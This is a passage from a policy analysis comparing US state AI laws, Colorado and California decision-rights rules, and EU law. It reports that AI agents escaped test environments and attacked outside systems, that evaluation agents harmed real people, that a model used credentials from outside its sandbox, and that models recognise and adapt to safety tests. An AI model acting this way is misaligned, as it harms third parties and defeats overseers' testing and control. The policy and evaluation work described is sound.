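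These limits exclude some very harmful events. If a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid and directs it step by step, the attack seems to fall outside SB 53's definition, because a human, though a malicious one, is supervising the model. SB 1047 expressly covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack. If a model commits 300 frauds of $5 million each, the total loss is $1.5 billion, but each fraud is far below the threshold, and the total would count only if a court treated them all as one incident.

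### Safety plans that companies write for themselves

A large frontier developer, meaning one above the revenue threshold, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework covers the company's approach to ten subjects, including the capability levels it treats as dangerous, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its own models internally. The enacted text does not prescribe any particular standards for these frameworks, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted the same of an earlier draft.

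The words "comply with" make a company's own safety rules legally binding. A company might promise not to release a model that can help a novice make a pathogen until tests show that the model's safeguards work. If it released the model without those tests, it would break the law. But it could weaken the rule before the release. It would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though no official would have to approve either.

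Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, giving details such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far third-party evaluators took part. A company that used none need only say so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full text for five years.

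Large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These summaries give the state some information about models that a company uses but has not released.

### Which incidents a developer must report

Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

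The definition of a reportable incident matters at least as much as the reporting deadlines, which have attracted more attention. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and this counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

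In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' computer systems, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. If an agent did this and stole a company's records, without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer, the event would probably not be a reportable incident under SB 53. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering it. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously without a user's request and the critical failure of technical controls, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.

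Europe has a similar difficulty. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the scope of the duty is unclear. By its account, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A shorter deadline would not help in such cases, because a company that thinks an event falls outside the definition will not report it at all.

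### Whistleblowers and fines

Employees may also provide information. SB 53 protects covered employees who report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, and an employee who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees.

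"Covered employee" means someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 1047 would have protected employees generally, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

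Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under SB 53, which go up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. Such a company may well worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that large developers must publish safety frameworks and model reports, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and register with the state by 1 January. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office called DIGIT will oversee the companies. A research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks and will independently evaluate advanced systems.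 This gives New York a permanent supervisor with some technical help, which may matter more than the size of the fines.

New York also started with a stronger bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Chip Dispatch's list of the final law's core duties includes no such ban. Both states thus moved from restricting releases to requiring disclosure, but remained concerned with catastrophe.

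Illinois's SB 315, also effective in 2027, adds a requirement that independent third parties audit developers' compliance. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft of SB 53 in July 2025 that would have required audits from 2030, but the final Act does not require them.

All three states have prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that a state agency can designate a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own. If a developer files a declaration that it will follow the federal rule, breaking that rule violates state law. This option covers incident reports in all three states, but covers safety frameworks and audits only in Illinois. The law firm thinks the clauses make a court less likely to find that a later federal statute implicitly pre-empts,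 or overrides, the state laws.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, citing these three laws as well as bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But New York and Illinois largely followed California, as they did with the compute threshold.

### The case for disclosure first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, gives the fullest defence of SB 53's approach. It starts from an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early rule may lock in a policy that doesn't work, but waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A disclosure law partly resolves this dilemma, because it produces the evidence that later rules will need. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices, while public bodies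 check what they claim. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request after the veto.

John Bailey reaches a similar view in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. His argument has some merit, because a legislature that had prescribed particular safety tests in 2024 would probably have written them for chatbots and might have missed agents that attack other companies' computers.

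The obvious objection is that companies write the rules they have to follow, which gives them an incentive to keep those rules vague. A developer can be caught breaking a precise, demanding promise, but almost never a promise to "consider appropriate safeguards". SB 1047's reasonable-care standard would have limited this problem, because a court could have ruled that a vague plan was inadequate. SB 53 instead relies on reputation, in the hope that journalists, researchers and competitors will read the frameworks and criticize the weak ones.

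The "verify" part of "trust but verify" is also weak so far. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require any official or outside expert to test a model. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They call SB 53 a critical first step and think more should follow. Since they did the work, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the pool of experts is that both companies and their critics recruit from, though they don't refute the group's argument.

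Other critics think even disclosure goes too far. The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and burden companies heavily. The right to redact partly addresses these concerns, but redactions make the reports less useful to outsiders.

### California's proposals of November 2026

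Newsom returned to the kill switch after the escapes and cyberattacks of 2026. In September he ordered state agencies to recommend tougher rules, and on 18 November the state published their recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent experts test models throughout training, development and deployment. It also recommends that officials be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

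None of these recommendations is law. California legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 proposals |
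|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the safety standard? | The developer, but a court can find its plan inadequate | The developer | The state sets a baseline |
| Must outsiders check? | Yes, in a yearly audit | No | Yes, at all stages |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 48 hours |
| Who can shut a model down? | The developer, which must have the means | No provision | The developer, and the state in an emergency |

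The proposals go further than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. Lost Coast Outpost explains that the state could shut down a system that has gone wrong if the company refuses to contain it. This addresses a weakness of SB 1047, which left the decision to a company that might lose a lot of money by switching off its main product. But officials would have to decide within hours, perhaps with incomplete information, whether to cut off a service that hospitals and banks may depend on. A shutdown order would also do little about copies already running on other people's computers.

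The cap on self-improvement would be a new type of duty. SB 53 requires safety frameworks to cover risks from the internal use of models, but it doesn't limit how much AI research a developer's models can do. The proposals would require developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, and would let the state limit that automation. The state would need a workable way to distinguish a model that helps engineers write code from one that designs its successor, with many stages of automation in between.

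The recommendations would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and require companies to report more kinds of incidents. In his September order, Newsom had asked specifically for rules on loss-of-control incidents like the recent attacks, Kuang reported.

In the November release, Newsom accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving AI regulation to the companies. Critics could make a similar charge against SB 53, under which companies write their own frameworks. The official description of the danger has barely changed since 2024, when Newsom already accepted that AI might cause a catastrophe. Changes in the evidence and the public mood seem to have affected the strength of the proposed duties more than the framing did.

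### Bans on uses and bans on systems

Both framings can also lead to bans. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited practices such as social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, and emotion recognition at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Most of these bans apply to particular uses of AI. For example, Article 5 bars a call centre from using software to infer its employees' moods, but not from using similar software on its customers' voices. Other rules apply to that use.

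The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would instead prohibit certain kinds of AI system. According to a critical article in the magazine Reason in November 2026, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It has not become law.

The difference comes from where each framing places the harm. If operators cannot control a system, banning particular uses helps little, because they would not be choosing what it does. A ban on superintelligence does nothing for a call-centre worker whose employer can read moods with a small, cheap program.

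Enforcement also differs. An inspector can check what an employer does with its software, but officials enforcing the Sanders and Casar bill would need to recognise a forbidden system before it was finished. The bill presumably lists precursors for this reason. The list would let officials step in earlier, but it also extends the ban to systems that are not superintelligent.

Some bans don't fit entirely within one framing. The EU's new ban on AI systems that produce sexual images without consent regulates how companies build a product as well as what they sell it for. California's proposed cap on self-improvement comes from the catastrophic framing, but it would restrict something developers do with their models.

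### What an injured person gets

SB 53 does very little for someone who is hurt when a company loses control of a model. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. Each transparency report must include a way to contact the developer, but the developer has no duty to reply. If the attorney general wins a civil penalty, none of it goes to the victim as compensation, and the victim would have to bring a separate claim under ordinary law, such as negligence. The Act does more for an employee who warned about the danger, because it allows whistleblowers to sue over retaliation.

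SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages, but it too gave victims no right to sue under the bill. People injured in a catastrophe would be as identifiable as a rejected job applicant, and their losses would usually be far larger, so the catastrophic framing alone does not explain why they have no claim of their own.

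## Rights of people affected by AI: notice, appeal and control over data

On paper, a job applicant rejected with the help of an AI tool has more rights than someone harmed by a runaway model. Colorado provides the most detailed rights. In May 2026 the state replaced its 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions on jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and public benefits.

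### One refused applicant in Colorado

Suppose a company in Denver receives 200 applications for an accounts manager job. A CV-ranking tool scores each applicant out of 100, and a recruiter interviews the ten with the highest scores. The tool misreads one woman's CV as showing two years of experience instead of eight and gives her a score of 41, and the company rejects her.

Before using the tool, the company has to tell applicants that the tool will play a part in the decision. A prominent notice near the application form, or a link to one, is enough.

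Within 30 days of the rejection, the company must send the applicant a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the tool used.

The act does not expressly require the company to give its reasons. The legislature left the details to the attorney general, who filled this gap in August with a first draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under that draft, a company would have to state the principal reasons specifically. It could cite "credit score and length of employment", but a reference to internal standards would not be enough. If a score was among the reasons, the company would have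 to disclose the score and the data behind it. The applicant would then learn that she scored 41 because of her short experience, and could see the mistake.

She can have the company correct the number of years, since that is a fact, but not the score, because the act excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction. However, the August draft would let her ask the company to repeat the decision with the corrected data, which would presumably produce a better score.

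She can also ask for a human to review the decision. The act requires a reviewer who is trained for the job, has the authority to overturn the result, looks at the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The August draft added that the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. No automated decision tool could assist the review.

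The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which is its weak point. The August draft put the burden of proof on the company and listed factors such as the company's size, the cost of a review and the harm to the applicant. It presumed that a review is reasonable when someone suffers a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need. Its worked examples of such a need concern housing, so it is unclear whether losing one job opportunity would qualify.

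The process is also slow. If the company rejects her on 1 February 2027 and takes all the time it is allowed, she learns of the tool's role on 3 March. If she asks for a review the same day, the company must confirm the request by 13 March and answer by 17 April. Somebody else will probably have the job by then. The August draft would suspend a rejection during the review "where possible", but that may not help her much once the new accounts manager has started work.

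### From a duty of care to a duty to explain

The 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have required much more of the Denver company before it rejected anybody. The company would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact caused by a high-risk AI system. Developers would have had a similar duty. The company would also have needed a risk-management programme and had to write an impact assessment every year and after any substantial modification. The assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, known limitations and risk of discrimination.

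The 2026 act omits the 2024 act's risk programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and duty of reasonable care, which the law firm Davis Polk lists among the most controversial parts of the earlier act. It keeps notice, correction and human review.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Which tools? | High-risk AI systems that are a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Automated tools that materially influence a consequential decision |
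| Duty of care against discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Yes, with an exemption for some small employers | No |
| Reasons for a rejection | In the act itself | Left to the attorney general's rules |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | Yes, if technically feasible | Yes, if commercially reasonable |
| Who enforces? | The attorney general | The attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

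PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Mintz, which found that the new act covers a broader range of technology than the earlier one and that a company may not escape it just by keeping a human reviewer. The act also has no exemption for small employers.

The act is much narrower in another respect, because it exempts most health-care providers and health insurers except when they act as employers. They must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and must disclose more if a tool decides who gets financial assistance. A Colorado hospital could therefore use an algorithm like the one that overlooked Black patients, and its patients would have no right under the act to an explanation of their own cases.

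California made the same change between SB 1047 and SB 53. In each state, one senator sponsored both versions (Robert Rodriguez in Colorado). California's bills addressed catastrophe and Colorado's acts addressed discrimination, but in both states companies strongly opposed a duty of care and lawmakers replaced it with duties to disclose. This suggests that the strength of an obligation depends more on who opposes it than on the framing. The framing may still affect who receives the information. Under SB 53 companies mainly inform the public and state officials, while in Colorado they inform the person they rejected.

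SB 26-189 also leaves Colorado's anti-discrimination law in place and confirms that a rejected applicant can use it against the employer or the tool's developer. The bill voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discriminatory use of automated tools (Holland & Knight, 2026). But the state dropped the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

### When a tool "materially influences" a decision

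All the new rights depend on whether the tool materially influenced the decision. Under the act, its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. The Denver company's tool clearly meets this test, because the recruiter never looks at anyone ranked below tenth. It is less clear whether a score meets it when a manager glances at the score but also reads every CV and interviews the candidates.

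In August the attorney general's office offered two tests and asked the public to choose between them. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips observed that the choice would determine whether the law covers some of the most common recruiting tools. A revised draft in October adopted one of the tests as a presumption. A score about a person would count as influential if the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it, unless the company could show otherwise.

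In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even when a careful reviewer independently reaches the same conclusion as the software. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had already complained that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's.

Crenshaw is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot know how long the recruiter spent on her CV, but the employer can find out and keep a record.

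The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November and kept a presumption that users of AI scores relied on them. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes an example from the adopted text. A hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees the AI scores is presumed to have relied on the scores, but can probably rebut this with evidence of the review. A manager who simply hires the top name on the list cannot. Employers can cite as evidence the reviewer's time, expertise and authority, and earlier decisions that went against the software.

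The October draft contained other duties that the Chamber opposed:

- Companies would have to name each source of personal data, such as a particular data broker or school. The Chamber wanted them to name only categories of sources. It argued that the act requires no more, and that large companies cannot trace everything their vendors use. The act's wording ("types, categories, and sources") supports the attorney general at least as well.
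- An applicant who asks for her data would receive her final score or rank. The Chamber fears that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. One score reveals very little, though someone who collected thousands might learn more.
- If another company holds the relevant data, the employer would have 15 days to list every such company and explain how to contact each. The Chamber wanted 45 days and a shorter list.
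- The rules would apply from 1 January 2027. The Chamber asked for at least another twelve months, and considered the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" too vague to plan around.

Consumer groups, by contrast, criticised the drafts as too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation, told the October hearing that many of the rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility for harm.

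### Where xAI's lawsuit stands

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 AI act in a federal court in the state on 9 April 2026, before the act was due to take effect on 30 June. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports that lawmakers had already postponed the act once and failed to agree on a revision in a special session, and that the US Justice Department joined the case against it. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May.

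The lawsuit against Colorado's original AI act continued after the act was repealed and replaced. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that the case might delay the new act too. Staney reported in early December that a court order suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge's decision. The adopted rules are also not yet final. Employers therefore have a legal duty from January that the state may not yet be able to enforce.

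A company that only offers a general chatbot may have few duties under the new act. The act excludes a chatbot if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. An employer that pastes CVs into such a chatbot and asks for a ranking probably can't rely on this exclusion, because the employer intends to use the chatbot for a hiring decision.

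### The same applicant in California

California's privacy agency has written its own rules on automated decisions, and companies must comply with them from the same day as Colorado's act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the two. California's rules cover only businesses that meet certain size thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue. They apply only when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a recruiter knows how to interpret a tool's score, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide differently, the rules do not apply.

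If the Denver company operated in California, its method might well be covered, because no human looks at the other 190 applicants. The rejected applicant could then ask how the tool used her information and what output it produced. The company would also have to let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human reviewer, unless the tool only assesses a person's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A CV-ranking tool may well qualify for this exception, so the applicant might get an explanation but no appeal.

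California's rules give companies a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions, because the obligations do not apply when human involvement is real. However, a company may claim that a hurried recruiter's review counts as meaningful human involvement. Colorado's rules give companies a reason to document what human reviewers do, which could create a lot of paperwork about reviews that would have been sound anyway.

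### What the EU AI Act adds

Kaminski criticized the first draft of the EU AI Act for giving affected people no rights of their own, and the final Act gives them a few. Employers must tell applicants when a high-risk system is being used on them. Under Article 86, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the national authority. The Act does not give affected people a right to a new decision or a claim for damages.

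Article 27 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it and how they will handle complaints. They then send the results to the national authority. The assessment is similar to the one Colorado abolished, but it covers all fundamental rights, not only discrimination.

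Most private employers are exempt from Article 27. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants would have to do the assessment, unlike a software company using the same tool for the same purpose. Articles 27 and 86 both depend on the Act's high-risk category, so postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 also delays the practical effect of both articles.

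### The GDPR and the meaning of "solely"

European applicants already have stronger rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, have mistakes corrected and, in certain cases, have the data erased. The organisation usually has a month to answer. These rights apply to old-fashioned filing systems as well as AI tools.

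Article 22 generally bars organisations from relying solely on automated processing to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

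For years it seemed that a company could get around the word "solely" by having an employee approve whatever the software recommended. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only calculated a probability and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the applicant would have no useful rights against either company, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the score was calculated.

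This reasoning could also apply to a company that sells employers scores for job applicants, if the employers rarely depart from those scores. The reasoning makes the European test more like Colorado's, although "draws strongly" is more demanding than "materially influence". A manager who treats a score as one consideration among several would probably be outside Article 22, but would have to rebut the presumption in Colorado.

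In a second judgment on the same day, the court ruled that SCHUFA could not keep records of people's discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register did, and that the people concerned could have the records erased. SCHUFA had been keeping them for three years, although the register deleted them after six months.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the agency had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Providing a formula would not be enough. One acceptable method might be to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. The applicant in Denver, for example,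 might be told that eight years of experience would have raised her score from 41 to 78.

The agency had also relied on trade secrecy, but the court held that a company claiming a secret must give the information to the relevant authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The Colorado act lets a company withhold a trade secret if it notifies the person, but provides no comparable procedure for the person to test the claim.

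| | Colorado, SB 26-189 | California's rules | GDPR, Article 22 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which hiring tools? | Those that materially influence the decision | Those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making | Those that decide alone, or produce a score on which the employer draws strongly | Those that filter or evaluate applicants |
| Explanation | Sent after a rejection | On request | On request | On request |
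| Human review | If commercially reasonable | An opt-out or appeal, except for some hiring tools | Yes, where the employer relies on a contract or consent | No |
| Can the applicant sue under this law? | No | No | Yes, including for damages | The Act creates no damages claim |

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

Two European measures share the name "Digital Omnibus". The one on AI amends the AI Act, delaying its high-risk rules, but does not change the wording of the GDPR. The changes to the GDPR are in a separate proposal that the European Commission published in November 2025.

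That proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. Employers would find it easier to justify fully automated screening, though applicants would keep their right to human intervention.

The proposal would also let an organisation refuse a request for data, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. In 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that a patient could have a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a possible lawsuit. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination wants her data for a similar reason. Depending on how courts interpreted "abuse", the change could take away one of her few ways to gather evidence.

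The proposal would also confirm that companies can train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the interests of the people concerned. People could object, and the company would have to stop using their data. The proposal would narrow the definition of personal data, so that information might count as personal for one organisation but not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone.

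### Training data: disclosure and deletion

Rights over a decision do not help people whose photographs or writing a company used to build the model. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources, kinds, approximate amount and dates of collection, and whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. The law gives people no way to find out whether they are in the data, and it contains no penalty of its own.

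The EU requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models, using a template that the Commission published in July 2025. Larger developers must include the top 10% of internet domains from which they collected material, ranked by the amount collected. A newspaper could use this list to see whether a developer copied its website, but someone who once commented on that website could not use it to find out whether the model was trained on their comment.

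Removing a person's data from a trained model is difficult because training spreads the influence of each example across many parameters. Regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about its facial recognition feature. Everalbum had to delete the users' photographs and the models it had developed from them. The Commission obtained a similar order in 2022 against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built on images from a facial recognition system that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

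Deletion takes away what a company gained by breaking the law, so it may deter better than a modest fine. But an agency decides whether to impose it, and a person in the photographs cannot demand it. Deletion is also easier to impose for a small face-matching model than for a large language model. Developers know that a court might well find it excessive if, say, 1% of the data behind a $200 million model came from an unlawful source.

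The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advised in December 2024 that they may also order a company to erase a model it developed with unlawfully processed data if lesser measures are not enough.

### Data as hazardous material

Policies aimed at preventing catastrophe treat data more as something dangerous that might get into the wrong hands. SB 53's security plans for unreleased model weights are one example. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained its DNA model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens.

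Under this approach, a 2025 US Justice Department rule cites national security to restrict the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia and four other countries. For human genomes, it applies to data sets of more than 100 people, even if the data is anonymized. The GDPR often lets people consent to the use of their data, but under this rule an American's consent makes no difference. The rule protects the country and gives people whose genomes are in a data set no right to see their data, correct it or have it deleted.

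The reason for this is practical as well as habitual. The rights in Colorado and Europe apply only when there is an identifiable decision about an identifiable person, such as a rejected application. Before a model helps somebody make a weapon, nobody can say who the victims will be, and a right to an explanation afterwards would be a poor safeguard. The state can act beforehand by controlling the weights and the data.

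The two approaches can conflict over disclosing training data. Disclosure helps artists and privacy regulators, but an attacker could also learn what to look for from a detailed description of the pathogen data in a biological model. Both approaches support protecting models from theft, because a stolen model can also leak personal data, which the GDPR requires organisations to protect.

### Will anyone use these rights?

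Critics of individual rights doubt that people will use them. The applicant in Denver has to read the company's letter, realise that it contains a mistake, request a review and wait for the result, though the job is probably gone. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because a person must be able to identify the grounds of the decision and find out what may be wrong with them.

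Colorado is unlikely to learn how many people obtain corrections or reviews. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on enforcement actions and on companies given time to fix a violation, but not on how many people asked for corrections or reviews. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

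A more serious objection is that some harm can't be seen in any single case. Suppose 1,000 applicants under 40 and 1,000 over 40, with similar qualifications, apply to a large employer. Its screening tool passes 300 of the younger group and 200 of the older. Every rejected applicant gets a truthful letter, perhaps mentioning a lack of recent experience with certain software. About 100 more older applicants would have passed at the younger group's rate, but applicants can't learn this from their letters, and a reviewer who checks one file may find nothing wrong. To find the disparity, the employer would have to compare the two groups, as in a bias audit. Colorado's 2024 act would have required it to examine this risk in a yearly assessment.

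However, these rights can affect more people than those who make requests. One borrower's complaint about SCHUFA led to a rule for credit scoring across the EU, and a dispute over a ten-euro phone contract settled what companies have to explain. Both cases depended on the borrower and the phone customer being able to go to court. The Colorado act does not provide that access, though a letter from an employer could still become evidence in an ordinary discrimination suit.

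Employers may also change their practices before anyone complains. A company that has to prove its recruiters really review candidates must give them time to do so and keep records of the reviews. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate. Under Colorado's rules, someone could ask that about any applicant with a score, including the many who never ask for a review.

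## Testing: dangerous-capability evaluations and bias audits

A bias audit tests whether a system's results differ between groups of people, such as men and women. A single rejected applicant can't see this kind of disparity. Laws about catastrophic risk rely instead on capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help build a weapon. Both framings lead lawmakers to ask for testing, and even for independent auditors, but a company that passes one of these tests learns almost nothing about how it would do on the other.

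| | Capability evaluation | Bias audit in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| What does it test? | A model | A hiring tool |
| On whom or what? | Tasks that the testers set | Usually records of past applicants |
| Against which standard? | Usually danger levels that the developer chose | None in the law; a rule of thumb from discrimination law |
| Who does it? | The developer, an outside firm or a government institute | An auditor independent of the employer and the vendor |
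| When? | During training and before release | Every year |
| What follows from a bad result? | Mostly whatever safeguards the developer promised | Publication, and perhaps a discrimination claim |

### How a capability evaluation works

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model would help a beginner make a biological weapon. The testers can't test this directly, so they choose a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. They give 50 beginners internet access and another 50 internet access plus the model. If 5 people succeed without the model and 15 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 10% to 30%. The testers then have to decide whether an increase of that size is dangerous.

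Hacking is easier to test, because the model can attempt it directly. More realistic tests reveal more, but they can also do more damage. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI agents by having them attack computer systems. In one such test in 2026, it also gave them internet access, since a human attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute's paper, reports that in a few runs the agents took "sustained action against real people", which was not part of their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. By October it could resume most of its testing.

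Developers also test how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do anything wrong. In November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2 this way in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) that the company had deliberately weakened. Help Net Security reported that month that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

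### Models that recognise a test

The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of the same model and found that in 96% of cases it considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of its conduct (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). OpenAI also says that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

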